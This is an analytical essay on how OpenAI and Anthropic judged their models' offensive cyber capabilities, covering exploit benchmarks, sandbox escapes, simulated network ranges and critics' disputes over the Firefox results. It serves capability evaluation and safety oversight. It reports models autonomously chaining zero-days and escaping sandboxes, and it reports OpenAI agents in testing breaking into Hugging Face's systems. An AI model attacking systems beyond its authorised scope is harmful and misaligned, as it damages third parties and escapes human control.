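OpenAI used this failure to discount the range result. It attributed the high pass rate to GPT-5.5's persistence and argued that the model's "limited performance in other evaluations to find and exploit novel vulnerabilities" indicated that it did not meet the strategy route to Critical, which requires novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

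The argument is only partly sound. A network with familiar weaknesses does not test novel strategies or hardened targets, so even a perfect score on the range would not have shown that GPT-5.5 met the threshold by the strategy route. But VulnLMP doesn't test that route either. An attacker might break into a hardened network through a new combination of stolen passwords and configuration errors, without a zero-day. Failing to exploit a browser is only indirect evidence that a model could not do this. A direct test would have required a hardened network with no planted way in, and the card reports no such test by OpenAI.

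VulnLMP is better evidence about the exploit route. OpenAI gave the model a lot of computing power and found that it usually got stuck choosing which leads deserved more work and turning crashes into controlled access to memory. Most of that work comes before bypassing a sandbox. If the diagnosis is right, GPT-5.5 would probably have failed on many of those leads even with the mitigations off, so the failure is a more convincing sign of inability.

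OpenAI does not state how many programs it tested, how many campaigns it ran against each or how much they cost, so readers cannot judge how convincing the negative result is. Three independent failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, whereas 60 would lower that limit to about 5%. OpenAI wrote flatly that GPT-5.5 "does not have the capability" in the exploit route, although the same card describes evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do.

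The wording about VulnLMP also does not rule out working exploits of lower severity, or exploits that worked when some mitigations were off. OpenAI does not report whether it tried weaker configurations. If GPT-5.5 often succeeded with a browser's sandbox off, it was much closer to Critical than if it failed there too.

### Outside findings on GPT-5.5

OpenAI's card summarises tests by three outside groups. Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, gave GPT-5.5 short tasks in three areas. The model's average success rate was 98% in simulated network attacks and 92% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 54% in evading detection. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long attack scenarios, GPT-5.5 solved 7 of 11 at least once. Its average success rate there was 26%, up from 9% for GPT-5.4.

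Irregular thought GPT-5.5 would significantly help novices and moderately skilled attackers, and could sometimes help experts. It doubted that the model's abilities would carry over fully to real attacks, partly because the model was weak at operational security, the precautions attackers take to avoid being noticed or traced.

Irregular came closest to endorsing the High rating. It believed GPT-5.5 "may remove some existing bottlenecks" for attackers, because the model could find and exploit useful flaws automatically. Apart from "may", its wording closely follows OpenAI's vulnerability criterion for High. The summary doesn't include Irregular's view on whether the model was below Critical.

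The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GPT-5.5 did better than earlier OpenAI models on a set of hacking challenges and a test of vulnerability discovery, but its experts saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex in their own probing. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.3-Codex High, so a small improvement is consistent with rating GPT-5.5 High too. It is weak evidence about how far GPT-5.5 is from Critical, because that also depends on how close GPT-5.3-Codex was. The summary of CAISI's findings includes no scores and no opinion on the rating.

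The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts. It was the second model to do so, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute reported that the first, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had succeeded in three of ten.

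The institute judged that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack "at least small-scale enterprise networks with weak security posture" by itself, once it had access to them. The institute meant networks with no active defences, little monitoring and slow responses to an attack.

The words "at least" make this a minimum rather than a ceiling. The Last Ones is weakly defended, so success on it could not show how the model would do against a better-defended network. GPT-5.5 failed on a separate simulation of an industrial control system. However, the institute found that performance in its tests was still improving when the model reached the limit on how much text it could process, so that limit may have contributed to its failures.

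The three groups' summaries neither dispute nor endorse OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-5.5 below Critical. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepted the rating in *GPT 5.5*, his review of the card, though he called the testing "pretty thin" and was not confident that it would catch a new dangerous ability. He accepted the result partly because of how people were reacting to the model, and he thought GPT-5.5 was "far enough from the edge".

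Mowshowitz also compared GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview, which he considered Critical. He thought GPT-5.5 was very good at isolated tasks but could not "synthesize and plan like Mythos". This agrees with OpenAI's diagnosis of the VulnLMP failure, but he was interpreting the same card and had no separate measurement of performance against hardened targets. He trusted OpenAI's tests to reveal a very large jump in ability, but not to detect a dangerous skill in one narrow area.

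### GPT-5.6 Sol and the second VulnLMP failure

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI separated the evidence for High from the evidence about Critical. The main ground for High was Sol's performance on 63 capture-the-flag challenges, which OpenAI had selected because GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved them. Sol scored 96.7%, well above the score OpenAI had set as an indicator of High. The smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, also exceeded the indicator score and received the same rating. OpenAI considered Sol's partial successes on VulnLMP further evidence for High.

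OpenAI counted success on capture-the-flag systems, which are deliberately vulnerable, towards High without discounting it for the lack of hardening. For Critical, it asked for exploits against software in standard configurations. This difference follows from its definitions, since the vulnerability route to High has no hardening condition. The challenges are still an imperfect substitute for "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", because their flaws were put there for the exercise.

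VulnLMP was the only test OpenAI assigned to the Critical threshold. It also ran ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SEC-bench Pro (which tests whether models can find flaws in JavaScript engines), but classed these as informational. Sol again failed to produce a full chain or another critical-level result. OpenAI explained the failure in almost the same words it had used for GPT-5.5.

In the card's one example of progress, Sol gained controlled access to memory through a flaw that GPT-5.5 could only use to crash the program. The card does not give the number of targets, attempts or partial successes, so a reader cannot tell whether this was one lucky case or a sign that the gap to Critical was closing quickly.

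OpenAI inferred from Sol's failure that Terra and Luna would also fail, because both did worse than Sol on tests such as the capture-the-flag challenges. The inference is reasonable, but it assumes the smaller models have no special strength in exploitation.

In its announcement of the Sol preview, OpenAI named two of the targets, Firefox and Chromium, and stated its conclusion more cautiously. It said that Sol had not autonomously produced a full chain "under the conditions tested", and that thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It cited this uncertainty as one reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release. Critics who object to treating "below the threshold" as "safe" could accept those measures even if they doubted the rating.

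Irregular found Sol about as capable as GPT-5.5, or slightly more so. One of its tests, FrontierCyber, uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

Sol's successes were serious, however. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model found and exploited high-impact zero-days in several real systems, including one that let a malicious app read other apps' private data on a common mobile operating system. GPT-5.5 had also identified the most severe of these zero-days. OpenAI therefore cannot justify its below-Critical ratings of the two models by saying they cannot find important new flaws.

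OpenAI's judgment that Sol is below Critical has to rest on the other conditions of the exploit route, such as the hardening of the targets. Irregular supports OpenAI on this point, reporting that Sol still had limitations against hardened targets. It also found weaknesses in coordinating attacks and in operational security. Irregular did not say whether these limitations placed the model below Critical.

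The AI Security Institute saw a much larger improvement. The Sol card reports that Sol completed The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5, although the GPT-5.5 card had reported one of ten. The institute also tested Sol on a second simulated network, Doing Life, which has anti-virus software on every machine and no outdated network protocols. Sol never completed it, but reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts.

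These two results resemble those of an exploit test run with the mitigations off and then on. The card describes the networks as similar in overall difficulty, and the gap between seven successes and none is too large to attribute to chance. But the attacks have different steps, so the extra protections may not have stopped Sol. The institute again said only that its conclusion holds for at least small networks with weak security, and added that real company networks are larger and more complicated than its simulations.

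In July, OpenAI agents running ExploitGym broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The intrusion is evidence about attacks on a live company, which neither VulnLMP nor the simulated networks could provide. On August 7, OpenAI still listed Sol as High and stated that Astra had not taken part. It did not discuss whether the intrusion bore on the strategy route to Critical, or how well protected it considered Hugging Face's systems.

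### Astra and the evidence for Critical

In that August statement, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal testing and expert assessment, and it published no scores. It had ruled out the same level for GPT-5.5 only 15 weeks earlier.

By September 1, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. It published most of the evidence two days later in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It had also replaced VulnLMP with automated tests and separate expert-led ones. Astra therefore has no published VulnLMP score, so readers cannot compare it with GPT-5.5 and Sol on the test that had kept those models below Critical.

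Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is among the weaker grounds for the rating. The benchmark uses known bugs and has no browser process sandbox, and OpenAI suspected that knowledge of old vulnerabilities had inflated the result. In one task, Astra could not exploit the bug it was given, then used a different V8 vulnerability from memory to run its own code.

The newer set of 20 V8 bugs reduces this problem because they were disclosed after Astra's knowledge cut-off. Astra scored 39% on this set, far above Sol. It also discovered two zero-days during the test and used them in its exploit chains, although the test had supplied it with known bugs. This is more relevant to the Critical threshold than the score, because it is direct evidence of finding and exploiting new flaws in a heavily examined engine.

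Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym and Sol scored 30.3%, according to noze.it's *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?* OpenAI does not state in its system card whether the targets' mitigations were on. They are off in ExploitGym's default setup, so Astra's higher score cannot by itself count as progress against hardened targets.

OpenAI also introduced Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 challenges based on the kinds of software it uses to contain programs, read files and control network traffic. All but one of the vulnerabilities were zero-days. Astra solved ten challenges and Sol solved one, which shows that Astra's ability extends beyond a single browser engine. But OpenAI says its security does not depend on these programs, which are a first layer backed by containers, operating systems and hardened virtual machines, so breaking one does not amount to compromising a hardened system.

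The expert-led tests match the exploit route most closely. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, source code, working copies of the software and common research tools. Astra could search the web and use up to 64 additional agents. Human experts supervised the work for safety and checked the results but could not suggest ideas or steer the research, so the tests met the exploit route's condition on human intervention.

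After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit chain that ran code outside the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the mitigations in the released version. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official stable release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

If OpenAI had stopped after 29 hours, it would have had no evidence about the missing mitigations. Steeply discounting the first result would have underestimated Astra, which needed less than half that much additional time to complete the task. The second test answered the question directly and required few resources relative to the importance of the decision.

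This is only one case, and OpenAI has not named the missing mitigations. They may have been easy to bypass, so the 12 hours should not serve as a general estimate of the time needed to turn an unhardened success into a hardened one. The error also shows how easily a tester can get the configuration wrong, since even OpenAI's experts noticed the difference only after Astra had succeeded.

In the other expert-led test, Astra found several zero-days in a hardened operating system and took less than 12 hours to build an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control. OpenAI wrote on September 1 that Astra combined multiple vulnerabilities, but the system card describes an exploit that used one. Either version is a success against a hardened target, but they differ in how much chaining Astra had to do.

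The case for Critical is therefore strong on autonomy, new vulnerabilities and standard configurations, but weaker on breadth. The exploit route requires "many" systems, and the card describes full success in expert-led tests against one browser and one operating system. OpenAI does not report how many other targets it tried or how often Astra failed. The zero-days in the V8 tests and in Sandbox Bench add some breadth but do not show complete attacks on many other hardened systems.

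I think OpenAI was right to treat Astra as having reached Critical, even though the published evidence does not clearly meet the full definition. Browsers and operating systems are exceptionally important targets, and a model that can break both without guidance may well succeed against others. Waiting for it to compromise more systems would have delayed safeguards just to settle what counts as "many".

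Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and initially restricted advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. These delays make it less likely that OpenAI chose the rating merely to advertise the model, but they don't replace the missing details about the targets.

### Irregular's more limited findings

Irregular tested Astra without public internet access and reached a less dramatic conclusion than OpenAI's experts. Astra solved 86 of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol on the same version. It found zero-days in browsers, phones and widely used databases. But it solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category, Elite, and Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

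In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports that the model found a new flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run code in the affected process. The test ran with the browser's content sandbox switched off, so a complete attack on an ordinary installation would also have required a sandbox escape. Irregular stated this limitation and did not present the exploit as a full browser compromise.

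OpenAI's expert-led test showed that Astra could escape a browser's sandbox at least once. This is compatible with Irregular's finding, because the tests were run differently. OpenAI gave Astra many hours and up to 64 additional agents, while Irregular ran a large set of challenges under its own conditions. The companies did not name their targets and may have used different ones. Irregular may also have meant something stricter by "fully hardened" than OpenAI did by "hardened".

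Still, Irregular's finding counts against assuming that Astra can reliably break any hardened target. The seven Elite failures are a small sample and are compatible with a success rate of up to 35% if the challenges are comparable and independent. Irregular's difficulty labels should also be treated with caution because they are predictions, and Astra solved a larger share of the challenges labelled Hard (39%) than of those labelled Medium (30%).

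Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it neither endorsed nor disputed the Critical rating. Its results support the claim that Astra can exploit important zero-days, but they do not show that it can complete the hardened part of the exploit route. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* similarly interprets the outside tests as evidence of both a large increase in capability and its limits.

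The table compares the outside results for the three models. The Irregular figures come from each model's system card, except the FrontierCyber figure for GPT-5.5, which comes from the Sol card. A dash means the cards and reports give no result.

| Outside test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular, exploiting vulnerabilities | 92% | 91% | 100% |
| Irregular, evading detection | 54% | 56% | 52% |
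| Irregular, long attack scenarios | 26% | 28% | 59% |
| Irregular, FrontierCyber | 11 of 205 | 19 of 197 | 86 of 226 |
| AI Security Institute, The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | – |

Sol scored about 10% on the earlier version of FrontierCyber and 15% on the later one, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable. Astra still leads Sol by a large margin when both are tested on the same version. Evasion is the clearest exception to the improvement, with all three models succeeding only about half the time.

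### The Zero Energy test

In December, the AI Security Institute published a test much closer to the strategy route to Critical. It built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way to break in. The institute consulted the UK's National Cyber Security Centre when developing its harder networks.

The institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both Astra models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer model, succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Sol failed in all of its runs.

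The AI Security Institute saw the results as a sign of rapid progress in cyber capability since April. The results also fill a gap in OpenAI's evidence for the Critical threshold, because the expert-led tests covered individual pieces of software, while Zero Energy required an attack across a network.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that made the test easier or less realistic: the models' cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the attacker a head start. These conditions affect the rating to different degrees.

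Switching off the safeguards does not weaken the support for Critical, because the threshold concerns what the model can do, and safeguards that refuse or interrupt an attack would hide that ability. Switching them off does matter when judging whether a member of the public could carry out the same attack with the released product.

The setup error is a more serious problem because it gave the models extra access at the start, whereas the strategy route allows them only a high-level goal. How much this matters depends on what the access let them skip. If Sol's runs contained the same error, its failures show that the extra access was not enough to make the network easy, but they do not show that Astra could have succeeded without it. Repeating some runs with the error corrected would test whether it could.

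The absence of defenders probably weakens the result most. Thesis9 reports that the fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, which could give a competent security team time to notice and stop the attack. Irregular's evasion scores support this concern. Astra was no better than GPT-5.5 or Sol at avoiding detection, so it could find a path through a network and still be caught before finishing the attack.

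Whether this counts against Critical depends partly on what "hardened" means, which OpenAI's definition leaves unclear. If the word refers only to the network's configuration and technical controls, Zero Energy is a good test even with no one monitoring it. If a hardened target also needs active monitoring and response, the institute did not test one.

Chance is not a plausible explanation for the success, since twelve successes in twelve independent runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. But repeating an attack on one network doesn't measure how often the model would succeed on others, and another well-protected company might have no comparable route for it to find.

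Even with these limits, Zero Energy is substantially better evidence for Critical than The Last Ones. The institute had not planted an attack route, so the models had to find their own, and stronger controls did not stop them. The missing defenders and the extra access leave doubt about whether the models could succeed in a real attack on a closely watched company, but the result is still more than another success against a weak network.

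The test provides little extra support for the exploit route, which concerns zero-days in many hardened systems. OpenAI's browser and operating-system results remain the main evidence for that route. The December report could not have informed OpenAI's September rating, but it supports that rating with evidence from a different kind of target.

The National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

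## The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview's Firefox results

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to release it to the public because it thought the model's cyber skills could help attackers too much. Anthropic reported that the model had written working exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine 181 times, a result that attracted particular attention. Critics soon pointed out that the test left out the browser's sandbox, and some concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger.

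The critics were right about the Firefox test, but that does not settle whether Anthropic was right about the model. The company had also published evidence from other targets, and outside organisations soon tested or used the model themselves.

### 250 attempts on Firefox 147

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a standardised version of the task on which Opus 4.6 had earlier succeeded twice in about 350 attempts. The model receives crashes that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox 147, sorted into 50 categories. As before, it attacks a stand-alone shell without the process sandbox or the browser's other extra defences, and succeeds if it reads a secret and copies it to another directory.

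Anthropic ran five trials for each category, 250 in all. It told the model which category to start from, but the model could look through the other crashes and pick the most promising bug. A trial earned full marks if the model ran its own code, and half marks for a controlled crash, in which the model controlled some of the values the processor was using but did not run its own code.

Anthropic shows the success rates in charts. *Firefox 147*, a web summary of the card, lists them as numbers in a table, where "any success" includes controlled crashes.

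| Model | Full code execution | Any success | Full code execution, two easiest bugs removed | Any success, two easiest bugs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 84.0% | 4.4% | 85.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 15.2% | about 0% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 12.0% |

Almost all of Mythos Preview's successful runs used the same two bugs, whichever category they started from. When Anthropic removed the crashes from those two bugs and repeated the test, full code execution fell from 72.4% of trials to 4.4%, or about 11 trials in 250. Controlled crashes rose from 11.6% of trials to 80.8%, so the model still made progress on the remaining bugs but rarely turned that partial control into a finished exploit.

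The 181 successes are therefore mostly repeated solutions to the same two problems. In total, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct bugs and Opus 4.6 exploited one. The 72.4% success rate shows that Mythos Preview is very reliable when a suitable bug is available, but it gives little evidence of how many bugs are suitable.

### A release decision without a threshold

Anthropic concluded from the test that Mythos Preview could reliably recognise the most exploitable bugs and build exploits for them. It gave a broader reason for its release decision, which was that the model had found and exploited zero-days in major operating systems and browsers by itself during testing. Cheng and colleagues later wrote that they were most concerned by the model's ability to combine the parts of an exploit into complete attack chains. The Firefox test can't measure that ability because it has no sandbox,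 which leaves no further steps to chain.

Anthropic started Project Glasswing instead of releasing the model generally. The project gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive use only. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) puts their number at roughly 50.

Anthropic states in a footnote to the card that the decision does not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In its assessment under that policy, the company concluded that catastrophic risks remained low.

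Anthropic therefore did not have to show that the model could defeat hardened targets before withholding it. But because Anthropic stated no criterion for withholding the model, outsiders could not tell which results had led to that decision, or what result would have led Anthropic to release the model.

When Anthropic launched the successor models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it wrote that models of this class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks", though it did not mean a threshold in its scaling policy. By then it could offer the model more widely as Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with added safeguards. When these safeguards detect cyber work, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

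### The objections

Some accounts of the Firefox results left out important qualifications. Schneier on Security said that Mythos had found the vulnerabilities used in 181 "usable attacks", but Opus 4.6 had found them, and most of the 181 runs exploited the same two. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the podcaster Rob Wiblin for repeating the 72% figure without mentioning the missing defences or the 4.4% result.

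Anthropic had disclosed the missing sandbox, but not very prominently. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the 181 exploits in the main text and mentions the missing sandbox in a footnote. The main text does call Opus 4.6's results on the same task "JavaScript shell exploits", which would alert a specialist but probably not a journalist.

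Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, responded within days in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He argued that turning off the sandbox had made the model's job much easier than it would be in real life, so the result was a proof of concept and not an immediate threat. He also thought open-weight models, which anyone can download, could already do much of the same work, and that Mythos Preview was only incrementally better than its predecessors.

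Marcus still saw some risk. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he used the model to argue for regulation, though he admitted he couldn't tell exactly how much trouble it would cause.

Philo Groves made a similar objection to the Firefox test. Newport, a computer scientist, reported in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* that Groves noted the attack required testers to disable common security features and built on Opus's earlier discoveries. Newport added that Mythos Preview had scored 83.1% on a well-known cyber benchmark, against 66.6% for Opus 4.6. He saw this as solid progress but not a nightmarish leap.

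Davi Ottenheimer published the most detailed criticism, *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, on flyingpenguin six days after the launch. Ottenheimer objected that the target was not really Firefox, that another model had supplied the bugs, and that Mozilla had already fixed them. The post also pointed to the fall from 72.4% to 4.4% and argued that the headline result depended on two lucky bugs.

The objection about the sandbox is correct, so the result should not be read as 181 ways to take over a computer through Firefox. The test also supplied the bugs, so it provides no evidence that Mythos Preview can find vulnerabilities. Supplying them is still sensible in a test of exploitation, because every model starts with the same material.

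The fact that Mozilla had fixed the bugs matters less, because a patch in Firefox 148 doesn't make a bug in Firefox 147 any easier to exploit. The fixes could matter if the model had learned the solutions in training, as *Against credulous AI hype* suggests it might have. But an early version of Mythos Preview was in use inside Anthropic on February 24, before the company publicly described Opus 4.6's exploit in March. This makes it less likely that the model simply reproduced the published exploit from its training data, although later training could have included it.

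Ottenheimer goes too far in claiming that, without the two easiest bugs, Mythos Preview was indistinguishable from Sonnet 4.6. The percentages correspond to about 11 full exploits for Mythos Preview and two for Sonnet 4.6. If the models were equally good and the trials independent, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The trials reuse the same bugs, so they are not fully independent, and the evidence is weaker than the 2% figure suggests. The difference is much clearer in the partial results, where Mythos Preview achieved at least a controlled crash in 85.2% of trials and Sonnet 4.6 in 12.0%.

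Ottenheimer also argues that Sonnet 4.6 recognised the same two promising bugs, so Mythos Preview was better only at the "mechanical follow-through" of writing the exploit. But the test was designed to measure exploit writing. Anthropic inferred from a few records that Sonnet 4.6 had picked the right bugs but failed to get controlled access to memory from them. This difference between the models is large, even if a human expert would find the remaining work routine. Ottenheimer thinks a competent human would quickly have settled on the same two bugs, but neither Ottenheimer nor Anthropic reports a trial with human experts.

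Two of the other objections are about skills besides exploiting bugs. The claim about open-weight models comes from AISLE, a security startup that asked small models to recognise bugs from Anthropic's announcement. A reader's comment under Newport's article quotes AISLE's caveat that it gave the models the vulnerable function directly, often with hints. Even without hints, recognising a bug would not show that a model could exploit it. The benchmark Newport cites, CyberGym, mostly tests whether models can trigger known bugs, which earlier models could already do fairly well.

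### What the Firefox test alone supports

Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 attempted the same task without a sandbox, so its absence does not weaken the comparison between them. Opus 4.6 rarely got beyond a crash, while Mythos Preview usually ran its own code. This supports Anthropic's claim of a large improvement in exploitation, at least for bugs as easy to exploit as the two easiest ones.

The Firefox result does not support the stronger claim that Mythos Preview could break into major browsers. Nobody repeated the trials with the sandbox on, so the model's success rate against the whole browser, with the same bugs and resources, could be anywhere from zero to 72.4%. For Opus 4.6, the same rate could be at most 0.8%. To support that claim, Anthropic needed evidence that Mythos Preview could get past a sandbox.

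### Which exploits crossed a sandbox

Carlini and colleagues offered such evidence on the day of the announcement, before the critics wrote. They reported that Mythos Preview had found and exploited vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. They also wrote that all the exploits they discussed worked on the "fully hardened system".

That statement is too broad. It can't apply to the Firefox exploits in the same article, and two of the Linux exploits the article explains in detail need a permission that most hardened machines deny. Each result has to be checked separately.

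In one browser case, Mythos Preview chained four vulnerabilities to escape both the sandbox around the page-handling process and the operating system's sandbox. The article also describes Carlini and colleagues combining a browser exploit with a sandbox escape and a further exploit, so that visiting a web page gave the attacker write access to the operating system's kernel. It does not make clear whether these are two separate chains or two accounts of the same one.

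Other browser exploits stopped earlier. For several browsers, the model found ways to read and write memory and combined them without help. In one case, the team then worked with it so that one website could read another's data, such as a bank's. That is a serious attack, but the description does not include an escape to the rest of the computer. "Every major browser" therefore means only that Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in each one, not that it completed a full chain against each.

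Human help is another limitation. Carlini and colleagues write that they worked with the model to make the browser exploits more severe, and this work produced the attack that reached the kernel, but they don't say how much they contributed. As with the Discord chain, this help might disqualify the kernel attack under OpenAI's exploit route to Critical.

The operating-system results gave clearer evidence of autonomy, but the attacks required different levels of initial access. Mythos Preview found the remotely exploitable FreeBSD flaw by itself and wrote an exploit that gave full control of the machine. As with Calif's exploit for the same flaw, the mitigations that would normally have interfered did not apply. On Linux, the model produced nearly a dozen exploits that chained two to four vulnerabilities, using some of them to get around KASLR. These exploits let an ordinary user take full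 control, so an attacker would already need an account or a program running on the machine.

The model also failed against some barriers. It found many Linux kernel bugs that an attacker could trigger over a network, but could not exploit any of them even after several thousand scans. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layers of defence. The model found a flaw in software that separates virtual machines from their host, but could not build a working exploit. Anthropic's system card reports that, in an outside test, an early version of the model found no new way out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox.

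Ottenheimer concluded from the last of these failures that the model cannot compromise a well-configured, patched target. One failed sandbox evaluation is too little evidence for that, especially since the browser chain escaped two other sandboxes. The failures do show that a model's success against one hardened target does not mean it will succeed against all of them.

Carlini and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because mitigations work in different ways. Some work mainly by making an attack tedious, and these may be weaker against a model that can carry out tedious steps at scale. Others impose a hard barrier that persistence alone does not overcome. The researchers put KASLR in the second group, although Mythos Preview bypassed it by finding an additional flaw that revealed the addresses. If they are right, the appropriate discount depends on which kind of mitigation is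 missing from the test.

Outsiders could not check the browser exploits in April because the vulnerabilities were still unpatched. Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic hashes of several exploits, which let them prove later that they had the files at the time. They acknowledge that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents. Ottenheimer was therefore right that the strongest claims still depended on Anthropic's word.

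### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Mozilla had the model work on Firefox's process sandbox, which the disputed test left out. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, published in May, reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 bugs found by the model, 180 of which Mozilla's engineers rated high-severity. Several of the bugs they disclosed could let an attacker escape the sandbox.

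These sandbox tests began where the Firefox 147 test ended. Mozilla assumed that the attacker already controlled the page-handling process, and simulated this by letting the model alter Firefox's code inside that process. The model then looked for a way into the privileged part of the browser. Together, Anthropic and Mozilla tested both main stages of a browser attack, but neither required the model to link the two stages.

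Mozilla does not usually turn bugs into working exploits. It rates severity by the type of crash and assumes that someone could exploit the bug with enough effort. Its engineers also saw Mythos Preview repeatedly attempt one kind of sandbox escape that an earlier redesign had blocked. Mozilla's account is strong evidence that the model can find flaws in the sandbox and weaker evidence that it can exploit them.

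Ottenheimer had doubted the count of 271 bugs because Mozilla's public list credited only three vulnerabilities to Anthropic. Mozilla explains that it groups bugs its own staff find under a few shared entries, and that the three credited vulnerabilities came from Anthropic's earlier reports. Ottenheimer replied in flyingpenguin's *Could Mozilla Security Hot Air Fill Mythos Sails?* that Mozilla offered belief instead of a before-and-after measurement. This objection has some force, because Mozilla improved its own tools over the same months and its engineers had already found many sandbox flaws with Opus 4.6. The bug count therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the new model.

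The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* compares models directly. It reports that Mythos Preview had a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. On The Last Ones, the institute's simulated company network, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

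The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts, so the institute said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Ottenheimer cited this caveat in reply to a reader. Ottenheimer accepted that Mythos Preview had improved but denied that the improvement justified withholding the model.

A retest in May added evidence of improvement but did not resolve the caveat. A newer version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had also given to its partners, completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial system that no earlier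 model had completed, in three of ten attempts.

The two versions help explain why people disagreed about the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that some comparisons used the earlier version, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, so they could not show a large difference.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, mostly tests of exploitation, into one index. It estimated that the version of Mythos Preview given to partners was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The index did not include the Firefox test, so these estimates do not depend on the disputed result.

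The index is still imperfect evidence about hardened targets because it combines tests with and without defenses. It includes ExploitBench, where Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview ran its own code on 21 of 41 bugs with the heap sandbox on. But it also includes tests such as the institute's undefended networks and ExploitGym with the mitigations off. A smaller ExploitGym result is clearer evidence of ability against mitigations, since 45 of the model's 157 exploits still worked after the researchers turned the mitigations on.

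Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos Preview's ability to find vulnerabilities. The number of serious flaws recorded across 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in model credits, and with that much spending, earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and reported four others that were false alarms.

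On this evidence, Anthropic was right that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploitation, and Marcus and Newport were wrong to call the change incremental. The claim that the model could get past real defences was also right for some targets. How often the model could do so without help remained uncertain, because the best examples were a few unpublished exploit chains that Anthropic had selected.

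### The test in Anthropic's later reports

Anthropic kept using the Firefox test for newer models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, reports 245 full exploits in 250 trials, or 98.0%, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5 and 52.4% for Opus 5. The target still had no process sandbox, which Anthropic now states in the main description of the test. But Anthropic no longer gives a result with the two easiest bugs removed, which would have shown whether the newer models could exploit a wider range of bugs.

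A score of 98% leaves the test little room to measure further improvement. Opus 5 also achieved at least partial control in 87.2% of trials, so these models differ mostly in how reliably they finish an exploit.

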